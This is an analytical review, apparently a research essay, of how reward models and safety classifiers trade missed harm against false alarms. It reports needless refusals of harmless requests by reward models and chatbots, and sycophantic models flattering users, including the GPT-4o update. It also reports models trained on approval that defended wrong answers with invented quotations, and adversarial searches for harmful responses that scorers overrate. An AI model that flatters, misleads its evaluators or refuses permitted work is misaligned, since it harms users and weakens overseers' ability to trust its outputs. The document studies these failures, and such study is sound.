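A large enough search will probably find a harmful response that a reward model overrates, even if such errors are rare. If a model overrates one harmful response in 1,000, a searcher who tries 5,000 independent ones has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that it overrates. If the model overrates one in ten, the chance is practically 100%. Finding one therefore barely helps the searcher tell the two models apart.

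I think the sceptic is right about frequency, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim otherwise. They write that their goal is to show that vulnerabilities exist.

A search that finds no misses is more informative. If a reward model missed none of 3,000 harmful responses drawn at random from ordinary use, the true miss rate would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

Harmful responses that score well can cause trouble even if they are rare when a process selects for high scores. An attacker can keep trying until one gets through, and best-of-N sampling and training on the score both favour responses that the reward model overrates. For a filter that checks each ordinary answer once, it matters more how often such responses occur.

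A search can say something about frequency if it reports its failed attempts as well as its successes, separately for each type of response it tried. The overall miss rate in use is then

$$\text{miss rate} = \sum_k u_k f_k$$

where *u*ₖ is the share of harmful responses in real use that are of type *k*, and *f*ₖ is the share of that type that the scorer misses. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of harmful responses in their original wording and 36% as stories. If stories made up 5% of the harmful responses in use and the rest resembled the originals, it would miss about 13% overall. A search that had learned to spend 90% of its attempts on stories would report 34% for the same judge. Anyone with the separate rates could correct for this, but the pooled figure of 63.5% from ARES doesn't allow it.

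The correction also assumes that the responses within each type resemble what a chatbot would write. REFORM's responses may not, since the search picks every token partly for its effect on the score. Researchers could measure each response's probability under the deployed policy, or sample the policy's ordinary answers and have people read the ones that score well. They would also need to report how often the reward model fails on the unaltered pairs, which was about a third of the time for REFORM.

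Comparing missed harm with false alarms requires searching equally hard in both directions. Liang and colleagues searched only with harmful requests, so they could not have found false alarms on harmless requests, however common these were. REFORM searches in both directions with the same choice of five tokens, but anyone counting its failures would need to sort them by whether a harmful response actually scored higher than a harmless one.

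## Whether human judgements are a sound standard for harm

Most of the studies so far used human labels to determine which responses were harmful. Eiras and colleagues, for example, used the majority vote of three people, and the count of Jev's confident misses on WildGuardTest also relies on human labels.

There are two reasons to doubt these labels. People sometimes prefer the worse response, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to prefer it too. They also disagree about what is harmful, so the number of misses can depend on who labels the responses.

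### Flattery in preference data

An answer that endorses a user's false belief can be friendly and fluent but still harmful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that human feedback rewards such answers.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data, in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the crowd-workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response they chose. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely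 to be chosen.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for comment. The researchers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two kinds of truthful answer, one that only corrected the mistake and one that also explained it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time.

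The 95% figure overstates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no details and the preference model may have scored them low for being unhelpful. The flattering answers were also unusually persuasive. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest.

Crowd-workers without internet access also compared the flattering answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user whose belief was at stake, so their mistakes came from not always being able to tell which answer was true, rather than from vanity.

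### When the model fits its labels

A reward model that learns this preference has done what its training asked. Suppose that a share *p* of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly that share, which requires a score gap of

$$r(x, y_{\text{agree}}) - r(x, y_{\text{correct}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

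If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, a reward model trained on their choices should score it 0.41 higher. More comparisons from the same raters would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias. A benchmark labelled by the same raters would count the model as correct for scoring the flattering answer higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. It defines a measure of bias among raters and shows that this measure predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement with a false belief were common. The paper also notes that in tasks such as programming, where tests can check an answer directly, a reward that favours wrong answers means that someone specified the check badly, whereas in preference learning such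 a reward can be an accurate record of what people chose.

If a reward model scores harmful advice above sound advice that its raters preferred, better training may help. But if the raters themselves preferred the harmful advice, developers need different labels.

### How much people reward agreement

More recent evidence suggests that the bias is real but smaller and less uniform than the 2023 results imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often appropriate because the user may be right. They had a language model grade how agreeable the responses in three preference datasets were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For the table, they subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable.

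| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–Harmless | Crowd-workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, the preference was strongest when a user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, where agreement could do damage. The preference there also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in the Helpful–Harmless data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

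These differences suggest that labels depend heavily on who gives them and what they are asked to do. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like, without being asked to consider harm. This may be why the reward model that preferred harmful answers for most harmful requests in *RM-Bench* was tuned on votes from this site.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference data are the main cause of sycophancy in chatbots. They tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Earlier findings conflict on when in training sycophancy starts. According to *Locating Sycophancy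 Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found it in models that had only been through pretraining, but a later test on OpenAI's base models didn't reproduce the result.

This evidence bears more on how chatbots come to flatter people than on whether scorers catch flattery. The three model families learned from preference pairs by methods that don't use a separate reward model. A chatbot could also pick up the habit before preference training and keep it because nothing in that training discouraged it. Sharma and colleagues made this argument about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They reasoned that training should have removed the sycophancy if the preference model had strongly penalised it.

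### Confidence as a sign of quality

Current reward models also favour answers that sound certain. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. When only the correct answer included such a phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. One of the five was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had preferred the sound answer in all of Puri and Prakash's advice pairs.

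This preference for confidence makes deceptive answers harder to catch, because a confident error scores higher than an honest admission of doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar finding that reward models give an otherwise identical response a higher score when it ends by stating higher confidence.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal state over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This correction did not work well for sycophancy, which they suggest is a more complicated pattern, entangled with features that do make an answer better.

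The experiment shows that a reward model can judge calm, fluent bad advice very well and still reward confidence too much. It doesn't show that human labels caused either bias, because the researchers didn't examine the training data.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters can go wrong by preferring a pleasant answer, or by looking for errors and missing them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often raters miss errors, and whether training models on human approval makes this worse.

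The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a long story, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide whether the model was right. In the second, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

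The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning and compared people's verdicts before and after. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which mimicked how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
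|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose even though the outputs were barely more correct. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

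A later reanalysis casts doubt on the claim that ordinary training caused this. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. A policy trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive.

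When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model and didn't repeat the human study. They found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

The figures from before the models trained on any reward are less vulnerable to this criticism and matter more for the question of standards. In the reading task, people approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%. The evaluators were paid extra for being right and used the full three minutes. If people label harmful advice under similar limits, many harmful responses could enter the data as acceptable.

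These were faulty programs and wrong answers about stories, none of which would hurt anyone. Raters may notice a dangerous instruction more easily than a misread plot. But the task is similar when the harm comes from a factual error, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning sign.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

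OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

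The checks before release had the same weakness as the new signal. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. Still, in this episode, ordinary users' approval did not reveal a harm that more experienced judges had partly noticed. The episode is also evidence against blaming reward models in general, because OpenAI said another reward signal had been counteracting the problem.

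### The human audit of Jev's passes

Labels from people who set out to identify harm should be a better standard than people's preferences between answers, but the audit by Lee and colleagues shows how uncertain those labels can be.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama policies with Jev's probability of harm as the reward. Two annotators then independently labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two training runs as "harmful", "harmless" or "cannot judge", using the same written guidelines. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, among them 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but that another guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, had labelled "unsafe" or "controversial". If Qwen3Guard was right, Jev had missed the harm in these responses.

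Only 8 of the 60 were harmful according to the final human label (13.3%, with a 95% interval of 5.0% to 23.3%). Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled "unsafe", the stronger of its two ratings, only 2 were harmful. The paper's conclusion that model-based estimates overstate the level of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine is based on these results.

When the two annotators disagreed, Lee and colleagues used the label from one of them, the designated annotator. At least one annotator called 20 of the 60 responses harmful, but they never both called the same response harmful. The designated annotator flagged 8 of the 20, so the second annotator must have flagged the other 12. If Lee and colleagues had used the second annotator's labels instead, the share of harmful responses would have been at least 20%. If a response counts as harmful when either annotator called it harmful, the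 share is 33.3%, and Qwen3Guard's count is three times too high instead of seven or more.

The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. The annotators disagreed on 29 of the 193 responses that both could judge, so *p*ₒ is about 85%. Both called most responses harmless, so they would often have agreed by chance. The reported kappa of 0.21 implies a *p*ₑ of about 81% and means that they achieved only about a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

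Some of this disagreement comes from the sample, since disputed responses produce more disagreement than ordinary ones. But the disputed responses determine how many harms Jev missed.

### Two readings of the audit

Counts based on models' labels may exaggerate the problem. Of the 60 responses Qwen3Guard flagged, most seemed harmless to both people who read them. In the two audited runs, Jev's confident misses made up about 1% of responses to harmful requests late in training, going by Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" labels. If only one in nine of these misses is really harmful, the figure is closer to 0.1%. But that ratio comes from 2 harmful responses out of 18, so the true share of misses that are harmful could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

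Alternatively, the annotators may have missed harm too. A response may look harmless to someone who doesn't know that a dose is too high or that a chemical step would work. In that case, Qwen3Guard's labels might be more accurate than the final human labels. But counts based on its labels can also leave out harm. Two of the ten confidently passed responses that the final label marked as harmful came from the group that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labelled safe.

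The performance of other judges on those ten responses doesn't settle the question. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them as harmful, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged the same one. If the final labels are right, the strongest judges available miss nearly all of the harm that Jev misses. But only one annotator labelled each of the ten harmful, so a judge that passed nine of them may have missed harm each time, or it may have agreed with a careful person who saw none.

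Lee and colleagues conclude that the blind spot lies where people also find the boundary of harm unclear. This fits their data best, but annotators can disagree for two reasons. They may understand what a response would do but disagree about whether that is bad enough to count as harmful, or one may have noticed a fact that the other missed. More annotators would help to measure the first kind of disagreement. The second kind needs specialists, who could start with the 20 responses that only one annotator considered harmful.

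The audit doesn't invalidate Jev's offline misses on WildGuardTest, because those were identified using human labels. It does make any estimate of misses during training less reliable if that estimate depends only on a second model.

### Ratings that change with the wording

People can also be inconsistent in their own ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In one of their datasets, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

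Both requests involve disabling protection against an accident, but the second sounds more like engineering. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but 7.9% of the paired ratings scored the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points.

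Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest did. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the consistent annotators are the better judges, majority labels understate harm, and scorers tested against those labels miss more harm than their test results show.

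That last step is uncertain. Consistency is partly a by-product of harsh ratings, because someone who gives every alarming prompt 100 will be perfectly consistent without reading closely, while someone who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. Removing annotators also leaves fewer votes per prompt, which alone could change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

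The analysis used only seven pairs of prompts. The reactor example also concerns a request, and a concrete response may be easier to rate consistently. The researchers' other dataset, PRISM, does contain ratings of responses. In about a fifth of cases, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by 15 points or more. However, most of the exact repeats they examined were not about harm. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

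The researchers report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain them. The annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits also predicted almost none of the variation, so a developer can't solve the problem just by hiring a different type of person.

### What counts as a successful attack

Studies also differ in what they count as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Many of the others used the definition that came with an existing dataset, classifier or set of judge instructions.

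The researchers then gave eight common evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. The first author labelled every response and counted 48 successful attacks. The table compares four of the evaluators' verdicts with those labels.

| Evaluator | Missed (of 48) | Flagged wrongly (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
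| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

By this standard, Llama-Guard-3 rarely misses harm and the HarmBench classifier misses nearly half of it. The choice of evaluator can change which model looks safer. The human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a negligible difference. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation.

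Many of the misses come from differing definitions of harm. The human standard counted fake news as harmful if it could plausibly deceive someone, but OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for it. It would be unfair to count these against the tool, since it was never meant to detect misinformation. Its false alarms are harder to excuse, because most of those on Llama-3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

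The human standard also involved choices. For weapons and hacking, the annotator counted any response that supplied steps as a success, even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted a fake news story only if it was believable. An annotator who required proof of usable help in every case, as the StrongREJECT grader does, would have found fewer than 48 successes.

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which contained most of the harm (39 of the 48 successes). The best evaluator, a language model with written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels. This is much higher than the agreement between Lee and colleagues' annotators, but Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, so it measures how closely an evaluator can follow one person's standard. They couldn't measure whether a second person would have given the same labels.

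Human judgements of harm depend on what the annotator is able to check. An annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country because nothing in it looks wrong. A label of "harmless" can therefore mean either that the response is safe or that the annotator lacked the knowledge to see the danger.

In some studies, researchers avoid this problem by inserting the errors themselves. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the researcher put the wrong patient or a tenfold overdose into the record, so nobody had to agree that it was a mistake. This gives a firm standard, but only for the kinds of harm that a researcher thinks to insert. There is no equivalent for advice about a marriage or a user's anger, so people's judgement remains the only standard for those.

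## How training data, cut-offs and base rates decide which error is more common

Even where people agree on the labels, reward models do not all err in the same direction. In 2024, published reward models made opposite mistakes on the same test. A single judge can also produce mostly misses or mostly false alarms, depending on the operator's cut-off and the share of material that is harmful. This suggests that neither error is inherent to scorers.

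### Three patterns in the first RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues ran more than 80 reward models on the first RewardBench. Its safety section includes 100 dangerous requests, where the model should score a refusal above a harmful answer, and 250 harmless requests with alarming words, where it should score the answer above a refusal. Three well-known models of the time gave these results:

| Reward model | Dangerous requests: refusal preferred | Harmless requests: answer preferred |
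|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 41.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 87.2% |

UltraRM preferred the harmful answer to most dangerous requests. Qwen preferred a needless refusal for most harmless ones, and ArmoRM was usually right about both. (The paper's appendix gives UltraRM 30.0% and 94.4%, which leaves the pattern unchanged.)

UltraRM's training data are a likely explanation. Its developers trained it on their UltraFeedback dataset and other open datasets (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). GPT-4 had graded the responses in UltraFeedback on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness (*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, 2025). None of these criteria penalises harm. A refusal to explain how to make a poison fails on instruction-following and helpfulness, so a clear and accurate explanation will tend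 to get the better grade. UltraRM also agreed with people's choices in only 44.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

Comparing two versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B comes closer to an experiment, because they differ only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback dataset. The alpha version preferred the refusal for 48% of the dangerous requests and the beta version for 30%, while both preferred the answer for about 97% of the harmless ones. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the data.

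Qwen's bias is harder to trace. It is a chat model, and RewardBench derived its scores from the probabilities it gives to responses:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here π is the finished model, π_ref is the model before preference training, and β is a constant. The score is high if training made the response more likely, so a chat model that learned to refuse often will score refusals highly. Each of the seven Qwen1.5 chat models on the benchmark preferred the answer over the refusal for fewer than 45% of the harmless requests, which suggests a cause in their shared training. The scoring method alone can't explain this, because the Tulu 2 chat models were scored the same way and preferred the answer about 90% of the time.

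OpenAI produced a similar bias by accident. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained partly on annotators' rankings of responses to safety-related requests. For requests that the chatbot should answer, only a third of the data included a low-ranked refusal, so the data as a whole contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. These rankings made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but the policy trained on its scores refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The reward model had been giving needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. After the researchers added a refusal to the poor responses for every harmless request and retrained, the new policy no longer refused everything.

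ArmoRM produces 19 separate scores, one of them for safety, as *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes, and another component sets the weight of each score. Its developers started from an existing reward model and trained only a new final layer for the 19 scores, according to the ArmoRM paper, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Some of ArmoRM's balance may therefore come from the older model's data.

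UltraRM and Qwen are now mainly of historical interest. By January 2025, a Skywork model had scored 95.0% on the dangerous requests and 96.4% on the harmless ones. Leading models also do well on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

### Separate scores for help and harm

A developer can also train one model to score helpfulness and another, called a cost model, to score harm. RewardBench included such a pair from Peking University. The cost model preferred the refusal for 99.0% of the dangerous requests but the answer for only 35.2% of the harmless ones. The reward model's figures were 3.0% and 78.8%. These results roughly match how each model was trained. A refusal contains no harm, so training on harm alone gives a cost model little basis for scoring an answer above it, and training on helpfulness alone gives a reward model no basis for favouring a refusal. The designers meant the two to be used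 together, in training that maximises the reward while keeping the cost within a limit.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset for training such pairs, with 265,000 answers from Llama-based models. People and an AI system together labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and about half were unsafe. For 166,800 pairs of answers, annotators also recorded which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was safer.

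The safe and unsafe labels give the cost model something that ordinary reward models lack, a meaningful zero. For each answer, the loss includes the term

$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot C(x,y)\big)$$

where *C* is the cost score and *s* is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. A score of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if the answer is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless. Adding 5 to every score would therefore make the loss much worse, whereas it would change nothing for a model trained only on pairs. When people graded the safety of new answers, a cost of zero fell between the grades they used for unsafe and safe answers.

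The accuracy of the border at zero depends on the quality of the labels. Ji and colleagues say that fields such as medicine, law and finance need further annotation, so a cost below zero is weak evidence that medical advice is sound.

They also graded unsafe answers by severity:

- Minor harm is short-lived, affects individuals and needs no outside help to put right.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law. It may injure an individual badly or affect a group to a limited extent, and it calls for professionals or the authorities to step in.
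- Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often targets groups, and requires a national or international response.

Nearly three-quarters of the unsafe answers were moderate. A classifier trained on these severity grades caught 94% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7.7% of safe ones. It assigned the right grade to 47% of answers at the lowest severity level, 85% at the middle level and 64% at the highest. An operator would still block a severe answer that the classifier graded as moderate, so the 64% accuracy at the highest level is less worrying than it looks.

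OpenAI's rule-based rewards keep the existing reward model and add a second score to it:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Each φ is the probability, according to a language model, that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains an apology" or "criticises the user". The weights *w* come from sets of four responses whose correct order follows from the written rules. For each pair in a set, the loss is

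$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

so it reaches zero once the better response leads by a full point. If a proper refusal and a harmful answer both score 2, the loss is 1, and fitting the weights pushes their scores apart.

On requests that the chatbot should refuse, a reward model trained only for helpfulness did not separate good refusals, preachy refusals and harmful answers at all. With the rules added, the scores fell into the right order. Flawed responses also outscored the ideal one less often for every type of request, including those that the chatbot should answer. But the same rules determined the correct order in the test, and they covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The result shows that developers can shift the balance of errors on purpose, but not that rules help a reward model notice a dangerous dose in friendly medical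 advice.

Mu and colleagues also trained policies with three versions of the reward, and team members graded the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | Harmful content, share of all responses | Needless refusals, share of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| With human safety rankings | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

These are errors by the finished chatbots, not the scorers. Still, one company using one training method got mostly harmful content, mostly needless refusals or a rough balance of the two, depending on how it supplied the safety signal. The human rankings in the second row already included the repair described above.

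Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used rules earlier in the process, to label the training pairs. They wrote 100 safety rules and trained a small model to choose five for each pair, favouring relevant rules on which the two responses differed most. A language model then graded both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average grade was labelled as preferred.

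In their cleanest comparison, Li and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from the rules. Combining RewardBench's four groups of requests that call for a refusal gives these error rates:

| Labels | Harmful answer preferred (490 requests) | Needless refusal preferred (250 requests) |
|---|---|---|
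| Human | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Rules | 4.2% | 10.4% |

The responses in the training pairs came from the same source, but the more common error switched from missed harm to false alarms. Most of the improvement came from one group of questions that chatbots are supposed to decline, where errors fell from 27% to 10%. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, but the same shift appeared with both 1,000 and 2,000 pairs.

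### Moving the cut-off

Operators can change the balance between the two errors without retraining. Jev's results on WildGuardTest depend on its confidence threshold of 0.93. Lee and colleagues also report results for stricter thresholds, up to 0.99.

| Sent to a second judge (of 1,609) | Harmful responses confidently passed (of 267) |
|---|---|
| 19.4%, about 312 (threshold 0.93) | 30 (11.2%) |
| 30%, about 483 | 15 (5.6%) |
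| 63%, about 1,014 (threshold 0.99) | 5 (1.9%) |

The number of extra referrals needed to avoid one miss rises from about 11 between the first and second rows to about 53 between the second and third. A referral doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since the second judge can also miss the harm or raise a false alarm.

Suppose an operator has no second judge and blocks every response about which Jev is uncertain. At a threshold of 0.93, Jev is uncertain about 312 responses and confidently passes 30 harmful ones. That leaves at most 237 harmful responses among the uncertain ones, so the operator would block at least 74 harmless responses. Raising the threshold to 0.99 without changing Jev's scores reduces the misses to 5, but the operator would then block at least 740 harmless responses, more than half of those in the test. The system's errors can therefore be mostly false alarms even though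 Jev's confident errors are all misses.

### Rates, counts and costs

With the blocking rule at 0.93, there would be more false alarms than misses, yet the miss rate (11.2%) could still be higher than the false alarm rate (at least 5.5%), because the test has five times as many harmless responses as harmful ones. The effect is much stronger in ordinary use, where harmful responses are rarer. Take a judge that misses 11% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and give it 10,000 responses:

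| Harmful share | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 50 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |

This judge makes 11 misses for every false alarm on a balanced benchmark, but nine false alarms for every miss on a consumer chatbot.

If *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, misses outnumber false alarms when the harmful share is above

$$\frac{f}{m + f}$$

For this judge, the break-even point is 1/12, or about 8%, but it varies widely between real systems. The table below shows break-even points calculated from the error rates that Ji and colleagues measured on their own data.

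| Classifier | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Misses are more numerous if the harmful share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 95% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 41% | 5.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13% | 10.7% | 45% |
| Ji and colleagues' classifier | 6% | 7.7% | 56% |

The comparison favours the last classifier, which was trained on the same kind of labels, and disadvantages the moderation tool, whose definition of harm is narrower. Still, the results vary so widely that a general claim about "safety judges" reveals little about the balance between misses and false alarms. If 5% of responses were harmful, most of the moderation tool's errors would be misses, while most errors by the other three would be false alarms.

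The share of harmful responses can also change while a judge is in use. In one of Lee and colleagues' training runs, a separate guard classifier labelled 10.3% of responses to harmful prompts unsafe in the first 50 steps and 3.0% in the second half. A judge that misses 11% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would go from slightly more misses than false alarms to about three times as many false alarms as misses, provided its error rates stayed the same as the policy changed.

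Jev made no confident false alarms on 1,342 harmless responses, but when harm is rare, this is weaker evidence that confident misses are more common than confident false alarms. Its true rate of confident false alarms could be up to about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. If 1% of 10,000 responses were harmful, that rate would produce about 22 confident false alarms, compared with 11 confident misses.

Base rates also make some confident misses unavoidable for a judge whose probabilities match observed frequencies. On this test, Jev's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for Llama-Guard-3 and 5.6 for WildGuard. A confident pass can carry a probability of harm of up to 7%, so the small share of harmful responses among Jev's passes is consistent with its probabilities.

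Counting errors treats a blocked cooking question and a leaked recipe for a nerve agent as equal. In the example with 1% harmful responses, the 11 misses do more damage in total than the 99 false alarms if an average miss is more than nine times as bad as an average false alarm. An operator who can put a price on each error should flag a response when its probability of harm exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

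If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%, and the operator will deliberately accept many false alarms. Severity levels like those in *PKU-SafeRLHF* would allow a different weight for each kind of miss, although someone still has to choose the weights.

A claim that scorers "mostly" miss harm, or "mostly" raise false alarms, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether "mostly" refers to the rate of errors, their number or their total severity. A claim about the number of errors also has to include the share of responses that are harmful, and a claim about severity has to include the weight given to each kind of error.

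### Misses that judges share

People who consider missed harm the main problem can accept this arithmetic and still argue that it concerns the wrong errors. An operator can reduce false alarms by moving the cut-off or using a better judge, and users can complain about a needless refusal. When several judges confidently pass a harmful response, no similar complaint alerts the operator. At a threshold of 0.99, five of the 267 harmful responses still got past Jev. A lower base rate makes such responses rarer but no easier to catch, and a higher penalty for misses helps only if the scores separate them from harmless responses.

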